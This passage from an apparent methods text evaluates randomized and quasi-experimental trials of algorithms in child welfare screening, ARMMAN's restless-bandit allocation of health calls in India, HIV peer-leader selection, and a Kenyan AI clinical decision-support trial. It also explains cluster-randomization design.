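| Racial gap in investigations, using the full 1 to 20 score | No significant change | Yes |
| Racial gap in investigations among children with below-median scores | 40 percentage points smaller (p = 0.03) | No |
| Gap in harm between girls and boys | No significant change (p = 0.101) | No |

A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is about a tenth of the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. That would be a worthwhile gain from a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. For injury visits, the interval runs from roughly 44 percent fewer to 2 percent more.

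The January 2025 version of the paper reported a larger fall in injuries, 29 percent, which was clearly significant. It included only the 3,431 children referred in the first year of the trial, a restriction that Grimon and Mills had not planned. They made it because children who joined late had little time in which a difference could appear. The county began showing scores for everyone when the trial ended in March 2022, and the hospital records stopped that June. The later version includes all 4,681 children, which probably explains most of the drop from 29 to 21 percent. Late arrivals may well dilute the newer figure, but it is safer to quote because it does not depend on a choice the researchers made after planning the study.

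The harm index result was fairly robust when Grimon and Mills weighted the index's parts differently, with p-values mostly close to 0.05. But when they counted only whether a child had made each kind of visit, not how many, the estimated benefit fell to 0.038 standard deviations and was not significant. Much of the result must therefore come from children with many visits, which fits the large fall in the number of children in the worst 1 percent. That group contains only about 47 of the 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills put the reduction at about 20 children, so a few chance differences could change the percentage a great deal.

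They also checked whether families in the tool group had become more reluctant to go to hospital. Both groups made about the same number of visits overall, and about the same number of less urgent visits and visits for cancer. Children in the tool group showed no benefit if the team tried to open their scores but could not. These checks make it more likely that the score itself, or seeing it, was responsible for the difference.

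Grimon and Mills's estimate of the financial return is weaker. They count each of the 20 children as a case of maltreatment avoided, at a public saving of $62,500 per child, or $1.25 million in all. They point out that a quarter of that saving would still cover the cost of the tool, but the figure of 20 comes from the unplanned analysis of the most extreme cases.

### The results for Black children

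Without the score, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Grimon and Mills report that the tool reduced this gap, and that the reduction came from children with below-median scores, for whom the gap fell from about 43 points to 2.

Only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6 percent, were recorded as Black, and only some of them had low scores. Race was missing for another 29 percent, whom the main analysis grouped with the White children. When Grimon and Mills used hospital records to fill in some of the missing data on race, the estimated reduction shrank by almost half and was no longer significant. Their registered analysis, which used the full score instead of splitting children at the median, also showed no significant change. The gap across all scores did not fall significantly either.

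The direction of the Colorado trial's result agrees with what Rittenhouse and colleagues found in Allegheny, where the data included far more Black children. On its own, the Colorado trial is weak evidence on race and weaker still on health. The estimated gap in hospital harm between Black and other children was 62 percent smaller with the tool, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.55).

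### Workers did not simply follow the score

Teams investigated about the same share of children with and without the risk-scoring tool. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores, though one might expect a useful risk score to work by prompting such investigations. An earlier draft reported a different relationship between scores and investigations. Grimon and Mills trace that finding to 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and they have since excluded those children from the analysis.

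The tool seems to have changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the tool group went on to have a slightly lower harm index, though the difference is only marginally significant. Because the two groups were alike on average at the start and the share investigated did not change, this suggests that teams with the tool overlooked fewer children in danger. Consistent with this, investigators found injuries in about 6 percent of the children they visited in the group without the tool and 11 percent in the tool group, although in principle they did not know the scores.

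The teams' notes offer some clues about how this happened. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the past and left the team freer to consider what was new in the call. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the differences in wording are small, and the notes vary a lot in quality.

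A simple model in an appendix to the paper describes how a score could help people who do not follow it. A team perceives a child's risk as m = r + ε, where r is the true risk and ε is noise from missing or misread information. The team's best estimate lies somewhere between what it perceives and the average risk α of all reported children:

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε))

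V stands for variance. If the noise varies as much as the true risk, γ is 0.5, and the team estimates that a child who appears to be 10 points above average is only 5 points above. Suppose the score helps the team read the family's history correctly and cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter of what it was. Then γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 8 points above average. The team is now less likely to underestimate the risk to a child in serious danger, even though it never adopts the score as its answer. The model assumes that the score reduces noise, so it shows that the explanation is coherent but does not test it.

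### Would the score have done better alone?

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in the control group if teams had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the team's actual decision matched the algorithm's, the outcome was known. Where the team had investigated a child the algorithm would not have selected, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. Where the algorithm would have selected a child the team had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

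Even with that favourable assumption, the algorithm did not clearly do better than the teams that had the tool. For realistic benefits, the teams did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Following the algorithm would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

This bears on Allegheny's policy of investigating by default at the highest scores. Among children in Colorado who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group and about 0.1 above average when teams had the tool. Teams with the tool had apparently found most of the endangered high scorers without being required to investigate, so compulsory visits to the rest would have gained little. The sample at any single score is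 small, and this difference was also not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

### Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the trial in Douglas County, which used a score with the same range and target. The score's developers had trained the model on data from the rest of the Denver area. This trial randomized whether a given team could see the scores on a given day. A family that was reported again was randomized again and could change groups.

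That design is much better suited to measuring how a score affects the team's immediate decision than how children fare over the following year. A child with two referrals has a 50 percent chance of one discussion with the score and one without, and a child with three has a 75 percent chance of having some discussions with it and some without. If the score helps, some children in the control group will get that help later, and the difference between the groups will shrink.

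Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describe the trial's impact as "unexpectedly modest". Workers who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones, but this pattern is only suggestive. The teams also moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic, after the county had introduced the tool. The tool may still have a benefit that the trial could not detect under these conditions.

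### Inside the meetings

Douglas County also let the researchers film some of its meetings soon after it introduced the tool. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. Three of the four researchers had run the trial, and none had helped develop the score. The transcripts record what workers said when a score appeared on the screen, which interviews and hospital data cannot do.

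Workers accepted scores that agreed with the team's view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people because the team had to choose between investigating and not investigating. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children placed in care at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

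When a score contradicted the team, workers usually explained what was wrong with it. They said that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it could not reflect a family's current situation. Some of these criticisms were correct. The model did not use the new allegation, so it could not account for a parent who had recently started drinking during a divorce. Others were guesses. Several workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not include those records. All the workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the numbers meant.

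High scores changed the team's decision in only two cases. In the first, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, the team had planned to take no separate action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with this plan, so the worker alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and suggested combining the two.

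The two changes should be counted against only the referrals for which teams could see the score, not all 207. The small number is still consistent with the statistical analysis by Eiermann and colleagues, which found no association between the score and the decision to investigate. They rightly add that workers knew about the cameras, that the tool was new to them, and that the county has since updated it.

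The transcripts are good evidence that these workers did not defer to the tool, but much weaker evidence that they corrected it well. In one meeting, a team dismissed a referral with a score of 19 and said that the number missed nuances in the family's parenting. The transcript does not record what later happened to the child, so it is impossible to tell from it whether the decision was wise or a serious mistake. Teams also tended to examine only the scores they disagreed with, so if a score and a team were both wrong in the same direction, nobody in the meeting was likely to notice.

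### Why the two trials differ

The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both counties, the score had little effect on how often teams investigated. If Grimon and Mills had measured only that, they would have reported that the tool did almost nothing. They found a benefit because they had hospital records and kept each household in the same group, so they could see whether teams were choosing different children to investigate.

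There may also have been a real difference in how the teams used the score. In the first county, the team saw it after hearing the allegation and before the main discussion. Douglas County told its teams to finish their discussion and reach an assessment before opening it, so the workers already had a position to defend. An early score can draw workers' attention to part of the family's history, whereas workers who see it late mainly agree or disagree with it. This explanation fits the transcripts, but neither trial varied the timing, so it remains a guess, though one that could be tested at little expense.

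Chance could also account for part of the contrast. The same modest effect in both counties could produce a result just under the threshold for significance in one and an uncertain result in the other.

### A score in routine use

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined a similar tool outside a trial. A large county in the western United States introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, teams that met in the morning could see the score but afternoon teams could not. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested.

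Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to choose a less intrusive kind of assessment more often. They found no matching increase in investigations of high-risk referrals. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though recorded use of the tool rose. Workers may have learned from the tool, or they may have kept opening the score without paying it much attention. The 17-month Colorado trial found no clear sign of learning over time, but it was too short to show what happens in a tool's third or fourth year.

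This study is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Morning and afternoon teams received different kinds of cases. Afternoon teams, for example, received more reports from medical staff. Haim and Vaithianathan write in the abstract that they used a difference-in-differences analysis, which could have accounted for lasting differences of this kind. But in their discussion of limitations, they write that such a design was impossible because unreliable timestamps prevented them from distinguishing morning from afternoon sessions before the tool was introduced. Even the direction of the difference in investigation rates depends on which referrals they include. Across 12,243 observations after the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 percent and afternoon teams 37 percent. In the smaller set of 6,845 used for the main estimates, use of the tool was associated with fewer investigations.

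The paper also compares cases where workers used the tool with cases where they did not. Removals within 75 days were more common when workers used it, at 0.36 percent against 0.13 percent. Workers chose when to use the tool and may have done so in the more worrying cases, so this comparison cannot show that the tool caused removals.

The paper's regression discontinuity analysis is more convincing. The screen coloured each score from green to red. Crossing most colour boundaries did not change decisions, but crossing from orange to red raised both the rate of investigation and the use of more formal investigations. Workers who largely ignored the number may still have reacted to a red warning, although the county had never told them that red meant "investigate".

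Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and ask teams to justify exceptions. They argue that the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did. But this comparison favours the score, because developers built it to predict removals, while the teams had to decide whether the current allegation met a legal standard. In the Colorado trial, which measured harm using hospital records, Grimon and Mills found little to gain from such a default.

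### From better outcomes to an aligned score

The Colorado trial tested whether the participating teams did better with the score than without it. They could have done better even if the score were a poor guide to what the agency wants. The main result, if correct, therefore shows that children were safer, but not that the score is aligned with the agency's aim of protecting them.

The score predicts removal, which the agency and the courts decide. If they have removed some children too readily in the past, the model will predict more removals of children like them. Grimon and Mills found that control-group children with higher scores had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, so the score does carry information about harm. But foster care and injury are different outcomes, and a score can rank children reasonably well on both while being inaccurate for particular groups. The extra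 investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that the score alone would have produced may be an example.

The workers' behavior also makes the trial weaker evidence for the score's ranking. If they had followed the score and children had then done better, the result would have supported the ranking. Instead, they chose different children among those with the same score. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule out that seeing any number simply reminded the team to think about the family's history, in which case a much cruder score might have worked equally well. In Douglas County, even a perfectly aligned score would have achieved little if workers explained it away, so a weak result there would not show that the score was poorly aligned.

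The result supports a claim about the whole arrangement: a team of trained workers, a score that leaves them to assess the new allegation, and a rule that they make the decision. The agency intended the score to assist judgment, and the teams used it that way. To attribute the result to the score's design, researchers would need an ablation arm, such as teams that see a plain summary of the family's history without a score. To test the choice of prediction target, they could compare this score with one trained to predict injuries.

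Such a trial would have to be large. If the tool's true effect is exactly what Grimon and Mills estimated, a trial of their size had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and statistically significant results from trials with so little power tend to be overestimates. To reach the usual 80 percent, they would have needed about 9,200 children. If the number on the screen accounts for half of the benefit and the reminder for the other half, separating the two effects would take about 37,000 children, or about 11 years of enrollment at this county's rate.

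## Randomized trials of algorithms that allocate scarce help

In the Colorado trial, the team was free to ignore the score, but some services let software choose who gets help, usually because staff cannot consider everyone individually. ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, was enrolling about 20,000 women a month in 2022, and its health workers could phone about 1,000 a week. Software chose the women to call each week, and the health workers tried to reach all of them. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers tested this software and related methods in field studies, most of them randomized.

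### Choosing whom to call

ARMMAN can call only K of its N women each week. Researchers model the choice of whom to call as a *restless bandit*, a term that comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The planner has to decide which of many arms to pull. Here each woman is an arm, and a call can change her chances of moving between two states, engaged and disengaged. The arms are "restless" because a woman's state can change even when nobody calls her.

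Suppose ARMMAN has one call left and two women, Asha and Meena, have both stopped listening. The figures are invented.

| | Asha | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of still listening a week later, once she listens | 60% | 90% |

The call does more for Asha next week, raising her chance of listening by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for Meena. But Asha drifts in and out on her own, so after a week or two the call makes almost no difference to her. Meena rarely comes back without help and rarely leaves once she is listening. The total gain in weeks of listening is:

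gain = (chance with a call − chance without) / (1 − (chance of staying − chance of returning without a call))

For Asha this is 0.3 / 0.9, or a third of a week. For Meena it is 0.2 / 0.2, or one week, so Meena should get the call.

Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible, because every combination of their states is a separate case. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed scoring each arm separately instead. Imagine that the planner receives a small bonus for each week it leaves a woman alone. Her *Whittle index* is the smallest bonus at which calling her and leaving her alone are equally good:

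W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call)

Here s is her current state, λ is the bonus and Q is the total reward the planner can expect. The software calls the K women with the highest indices. In the example, the index equals the gain calculated above if calls to women who are already listening change nothing and later weeks count as much as earlier ones.

ARMMAN does not know these probabilities for a new woman and has little data on any one person. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns. It matched each new woman to a group using her age, education, income and other registration details, and used that group's probabilities for her. In simulations, a rule that looked only one week ahead, and so would have chosen Asha, could do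 worse than picking women at random.

### The first field trial and SAHELI

Mate and colleagues then ran a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, whom they randomly divided into three groups of about 7,668. In the first group, ARMMAN made no calls of its own, although any woman could still request one. In the second, staff called women in order of enrolment, a system known as round robin. In the third, staff called the women with the highest Whittle indices. Staff made about 225 calls a week in each of the last two groups and did not know which group a woman was in.

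The outcome was the number of "engagement drops", or weeks of listening lost compared with each woman's starting state. A woman who was listening at the start and then missed three weeks adds three drops, and a woman who starts listening subtracts some. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Round robin prevented 101 (5 percent) and the index prevented 622 (32 percent).

The 32 percent reduction is a small absolute change because there were few drops to begin with. The 622 extra weeks of listening raise the share of all the women who listen in an average week by about 1.2 percentage points. But only a fifth of the women got a call, and the gain works out to about four extra weeks of listening for every ten calls, which may well be worth a health worker's time.

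Comparing the index group with the group that received no calls tests the calls and the algorithm together, and the difference was significant (p = 0.044). Only the comparison with the round-robin group tests the algorithm alone, because staff made equally many calls in both groups. The index group had 28 percent fewer drops than the round-robin group (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues count this as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 it is suggestive.

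They also report that 31 percent of the disengaged women the index selected in the first week were listening by week seven, compared with 14 percent of those selected by round robin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index was designed to pick women who were likely to respond, and some of them might have returned anyway.

ARMMAN put a revised system, called SAHELI, into routine use in April 2022. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,000 women in the SAHELI group with an equally large holdout group that got no calls over 12 weeks. SAHELI reduced engagement drops by 30.5 percent, close to the result of the first trial. Women in the SAHELI group also listened for a total of 60,000 more seconds, or 12 seconds per woman over three months, counting those who never got a call. The researchers describe making the two groups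 similar in engagement and background but do not describe assigning women at random, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than the trial's.

The comparison with the holdout group also could not show whether the index was better than another way of choosing whom to call, because the holdout group got no calls. An agency that already makes calls and is thinking of buying an algorithm needs to see it compared with another method, such as round robin.

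### Two ways of training the same system

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year SAHELI project, describes a later trial that compared two versions of the software. Researchers randomly assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. One group got no calls. In the other two, staff called 300 women a week for six weeks.

The first version used *two-stage learning*, in which a model learned to predict each woman's listening as accurately as possible and the software then calculated the indices from its predictions. The second used *decision-focused learning*, which trains the model directly on how much listening its choices would have produced in past data. Training for overall accuracy doesn't account for whether an error affects who gets a call. Even a small error about a woman near the cut-off can change the choice, while a model can make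 large errors about women who would never be near the top of the list without affecting it.

Compared with no calls, the decision-focused version cut engagement drops by 31 percent and the two-stage version cut them by 10 percent. Both versions used the same number of calls, so the gap reflects how the developers trained the model. The two-stage group was in effect an ablation arm, which is very rare in field studies of social-service AI. The comparison tested a way to fit software more closely to a chosen metric, but not whether the metric was well chosen.

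### When people's treatments depend on one another

In these trials, a person's treatment, and therefore their outcome, depends on who else is in the pool, a statistical problem that ordinary drug trials do not have. Suppose a charity can call 100 women and the algorithm ranks one woman 101st. She would have got a call if any woman ranked above her had not enrolled.

Standard tests assume that each person's result is independent of the others. That would hold if the charity called everyone whose score passed a fixed threshold, because each decision would depend only on that woman's score. When the number of calls is fixed, the algorithm makes one joint decision about the whole pool. In that sense, a trial that runs the algorithm once on 5,000 people has observed one unit, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals are not guaranteed to be right. The researchers who ran the first two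 trials acknowledged this.

They had also compared everyone in the algorithm's group with everyone in the control group. That is a fair comparison but a noisy one, because it includes people whom the algorithm would not select, and their outcomes vary for unrelated reasons. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, propose running the algorithm on the control group too, without acting on its choices:

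effect per call = (average outcome of the women it selected for a call) − (average outcome of the control women it would have selected)

They call this the *subgroup estimator*. For example, suppose each group has 10,000 women, the charity calls 1,000 of them, and each call adds 0.4 weeks of listening on average. If listening time has a standard deviation of 3 weeks, comparing whole groups gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a call from about −0.4 to 1.2 weeks, which includes zero. The subgroup estimator gives about 0.1 to 0.7 weeks. Comparing whole groups would require about ten times as many women for the same precision.

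The method also solves the problem of dependence, at least in large samples. In a big pool, the score of the last person to get a call hardly changes from one pool to the next. Choosing the top 10 percent is then almost the same as choosing everyone above a fixed score, so each person's selection barely depends on who else is in the pool. Boehmer and colleagues use this to prove that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the pool grows, and derive a formula for its confidence interval. In simulations with 5,000 people per group, their 95 percent intervals contained the true effect between 93.5 and 94.7 percent of the time.

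The proof assumes that the people in both groups are independent draws from the same population. It also assumes that everyone the algorithm selects in the treatment group gets the help, that the researchers can calculate the same scores in the control group, and that each person's outcome depends only on whether that person got help. A housing trial would break this last assumption if both groups drew on the same stock of flats, since every flat that went to one group would be unavailable to the other. Randomizing whole sites can sometimes avoid this problem.

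In *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues applied the method to the trial of 9,000 women. Over the first ten weeks, they could not establish that the two-stage version's calls helped the women who got them on average. The evidence for the decision-focused version was borderline for everyone who got a call, but clear for women who got one in the first week. Their proof fully covers only the first-week result without adjustment for the women's characteristics. For repeated weekly choices and adjusted estimates, they rely on simulations, which suggest the confidence intervals are still about right.

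The reanalysis also raises doubts about the trial's design. Staff called 60 percent of the women in each treatment group, partly because the older method of analysis needed many calls to detect an effect. But the more calls a charity can make, the less it matters whom it calls first. A trial with fewer calls would be cheaper and more like a service in which most people get no call.

### Does more listening lead to better health?

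Listening is a surrogate outcome. ARMMAN wants mothers and babies to be healthier, which requires a mother to answer the automated call, listen, remember the advice and act on it. Earlier studies had found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge and infant care, but those studies evaluated the message programme itself. A health worker's call only gets women who already receive the messages to listen somewhat more. Testing the surrogate requires measuring whether this extra listening also improves knowledge or leads to healthier behaviour.

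Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, with 60,464 women, half of whom were eligible for calls. Those who received a call listened for 7.4 seconds longer per message over the next 12 messages (p < 0.001), a total of 89 seconds, or about one and a half average messages. In a later survey of health knowledge and practices, their total scores were not significantly higher than those of comparable women in the control group (p = 0.13).

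Even that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the calls. It included only 218 women whose listening had risen relative to others after the call, each paired with a similar control woman. Women whose listening improves may be more interested in health advice anyway. The differences were smaller across all the women who answered the survey.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up trial with better questions and a new method of comparison. The researchers registered the trial publicly and divided 34,453 women who had registered in late 2023 between a group eligible for calls and a group that got none. Listening fell by 8.5 percent in the control group and rose by 3.6 percent among women who got a call. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group then surveyed 701 women who had received calls and 850 from the control group whom the algorithm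 would have selected. The paper highlights three results.

| Survey question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron pills after delivery | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

These results are closer to evidence about health, because taking calcium is a behaviour that the messages recommend. There are several reasons to be less confident than the five-year review by Verma and colleagues, which concludes that better engagement leads directly to significant improvements in health behaviour.

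The researchers compared the two groups on 22 questions. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, the chance of at least two p-values below 0.05 would be about 30 percent. A standard correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the results meets that threshold.

The figures also come from only two of the three monthly cohorts. In the third, women who got calls listened more than the control group, but their survey answers were not significantly better. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that women in this cohort were already listening a lot, so a little more listening taught them little new. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, listening is a limited surrogate, because extra listening may help one group of women and do almost nothing for another.

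The birth-weight result is hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge. About 99 percent of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The scoring counted an answer as correct only if the weight was at least 2.5 kilograms, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 would have scored zero. The difference may mean that fewer babies in the called group were small, which would be important, but it does not show that mothers in that group were better informed.

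The survey also left out the women who were selected for a call but did not answer it, about 23 percent of those selected. The researchers could not remove the equivalent women from the control group, because nobody had tried to phone them. This could bias the comparison, since women who answer calls may also be more likely to take their pills. The bias is probably reduced because everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey call, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Including every selected woman, whether or not she answered, would have given an intention-to-treat effect.

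Even if the calcium result is correct, it does not fully validate listening as a surrogate. A conversation with a health worker might encourage a woman to take her pills whether or not she listens to more messages afterward. Researchers could test this by sending some women a reminder that increases listening without any conversation. Because the control group got no calls, the result supports AI-chosen calls over no calls, but does not show that the algorithm itself improved health.

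### When to place the automated calls

The Indian government's Kilkari programme, which ARMMAN helps to run, sends similar messages to more than 10 million registered mothers. It calls at random times and tries up to nine times a week if nobody picks up. A woman who shares a phone with her husband may be reachable only in the evening. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm that learns which of seven daily time slots suits each woman. The algorithm learns faster by assuming that many women have similar answering patterns.

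The trial took place in two districts of Odisha. For three weeks, the programme called all the women at random times. For the next two weeks, the researchers used the algorithm for 6,490 women, while the programme continued to call the other 6,416 at random times. Women in the algorithm group answered 46.3 percent of calls, against 44.8 percent in the control group (p = 0.0006).

Random timing is a good comparator because it is what Kilkari uses. But the algorithm group was already half a point ahead before the change, so the improvement may be nearer one point than one and a half, although that earlier difference could easily have been chance. The p-value also appears to be calculated as if the roughly 50,000 call attempts were independent, when many of them went to the same women, so the true uncertainty is larger.

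Picking up the phone is a more distant surrogate for health than listening to the message. Over the two weeks, 6.6 percent of women never picked up with the algorithm, compared with 7.0 percent without it. The main benefit may therefore be fewer repeat calls, which would save money in a programme of this size even if few additional women hear the messages. The trial did not measure knowledge or health.

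### Peer leaders for homeless young people

Researchers in the United States used an algorithm to choose which homeless young people to train as peer leaders in HIV prevention. Young people who are homeless have a much higher risk of HIV, and peer leaders encourage their friends to use condoms and get tested. Training is expensive, so a centre can train only a few. Public health workers usually choose the most popular young people, but popular people often have the same friends, so some groups may hear nothing.

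The algorithm, CHANGE, searches for a set of leaders who together will reach as many people as possible. Social workers first ask a sample of the young people to name those they regularly spend time with. Half of the sample is chosen at random, and the other half are friends named by the first half, because people named as friends tend to be well connected. Nobody knows how likely one person is to pass advice on to another, so CHANGE chooses leaders who would do fairly well whatever the probability. In pilots, only about half of those invited came to the training, so CHANGE chooses leaders in several rounds, based on who attended the earlier ones.

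*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) tested CHANGE over two years with 713 young people at drop-in centres across three sites in a large US city. In one arm CHANGE chose the leaders, in another the most popular young people were the leaders, and the third had no intervention. Key risk behaviours for HIV fell significantly only in the CHANGE arm.

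The trial's strengths are that it compared the algorithm with the method professionals normally use and measured behaviour instead of how far the advice had spread. But a significant fall in one arm and a non-significant fall in another do not by themselves show that the arms differ. If risky behaviour fell by 10 points in one arm and 6 in the other, each with a margin of error of 8 points, only the first fall would be significant, but the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

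The participants also influenced one another, which was the purpose of the intervention. Boehmer and colleagues' method would not work here because a young person's outcome depends on which friends got the training. The natural unit is a network of friends at a centre, and a trial with three sites has few of these, however many individuals enrol.

An earlier pilot showed why the researchers were right to measure behaviour. Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016), in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, followed 62 young people without a comparison group. After a month, 72 percent of those still in the study said they had talked to a peer leader about HIV prevention. The share who had taken an HIV test in the past six months rose from 58 to 82 percent, then fell to 76 percent at three months. Condom use barely changed. Conversations might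 have been a reasonable surrogate for testing but would have been misleading for condom use. Only 38 of the 62 remained at three months, so even the rise in testing is uncertain.

### The chosen metric and the community's wishes

A trial can show that an algorithm raises a metric, but the trial's designers choose the metric. ARMMAN's experts helped define engagement, and the software counts every engaged woman equally, whatever her income or the risk to her pregnancy. That aim is defensible, but a community might prefer to reach the poorest women first, even if fewer women listened overall.

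ARMMAN wanted to favour women with less income and education. Verma and colleagues found that 5.5 percent of the women getting SAHELI's calls had no formal education, compared with 2.8 percent of all those enrolled. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40 percent of those who got calls and about 30 percent of those enrolled. This is evidence that the allocation matched one of the charity's stated priorities. But nobody had written that priority into the objective. The match arose because women's circumstances happened to be related to their expected gain, and retraining could weaken it without anyone intending to. Researchers later proposed reward functions written from plain-language instructions, partly to give staff direct control over such priorities.

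ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so nobody could check whether the calls were allocated fairly across those groups. SAHELI excluded women who had not listened to any message for six weeks, because many of their phone numbers were wrong or out of service. This rule avoids wasted calls, but it also excludes some women who have lost access to a phone, whom a community might consider most in need.

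The health workers may not have fully understood what the software was doing. One said in an interview that SAHELI helped them reach "those who need this call the most". But the index ranks women by expected gain, so a woman in great need who is unlikely to respond gets a low rank. If staff believe the list reflects need, they have less reason to look for women it has missed.

There is little evidence from the mothers about how they viewed these programmes. Mate and colleagues collected no feedback from participants in the first trial. For SAHELI, researchers later reached 306 women who had received a call a year earlier. Of the 134 who remembered it, about half said they listened more regularly after learning more about the programme, and 22 percent said the call had not really helped. The researchers surveyed only women who had received a call, and asked them whether it had been useful.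 To learn whether mothers agreed with the allocation, they would also have needed to survey women who got no call, and to ask mothers whether the next call should go to the woman most likely to start listening again or to the one who would be worst off without it.

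## Cluster and stepped-wedge trials

ARMMAN's researchers could randomize individual women because a call to one woman was unlikely to change how health workers treated another. With most tools for caseworkers, the effects spread between cases. A worker who uses an AI assistant on some cases learns from it and applies the lesson to the rest, and an office that adopts a tool may reorganize its meetings and forms around it. Researchers then have to randomize workers, teams or offices instead of individual cases, which requires far more cases.

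### When one case affects the next

Suppose a housing agency randomly assigns half its clients to a tool that reminds caseworkers to ask about rent arrears. After a month or two, the caseworkers ask every client. The control group now gets part of the benefit, so the trial underestimates the tool's effect. Researchers call this *contamination*. If 40 percent of the benefit spills over, a true gain of ten percentage points looks like six. The first Colorado trial ran this risk because it randomized households while the same workers discussed families with and without a score.

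*Cluster randomization* randomly assigns whole groups rather than individuals. Wilder and Zhou recommend it when an algorithm operates across a whole service centre or school and cannot be limited to particular people. The best cluster is usually the smallest unit that keeps what staff learn from the tool from spreading to the comparison group. That may be one worker for a writing tool, but an entire office for a tool that changes how staff divide cases.

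*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. A language model read the officer's notes during each consultation and offered advice unprompted. An officer could not realistically forget that advice when seeing the next patient, so the researchers randomized officers rather than patients, giving the tool to 52 and withholding it from 51.

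Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the 4,693 patients in the tool group and 2.0 percent of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the control group. The tool clearly improved the officers' notes, but it remains uncertain whether it improved patients' health.

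The trial also provides evidence on oversight. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool raised its most serious alert and judged its advice safe or mostly safe in 92 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent, and the experts considered the officer's response justified in 28 percent. Officers were free to correct the tool, but they often seem to have rejected good advice.

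Some contamination remained because officers in both groups worked side by side and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access. Randomizing clinics would have reduced this contamination but left the trial with 16 clusters instead of 103.

### The design effect

Clients of the same office tend to have similar outcomes because they share its managers, staff and local rents. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, clients of the same office are no more alike than clients of different offices. If ρ is 1, all clients of an office have the same outcome, so measuring a hundred of them provides no more information than measuring one.

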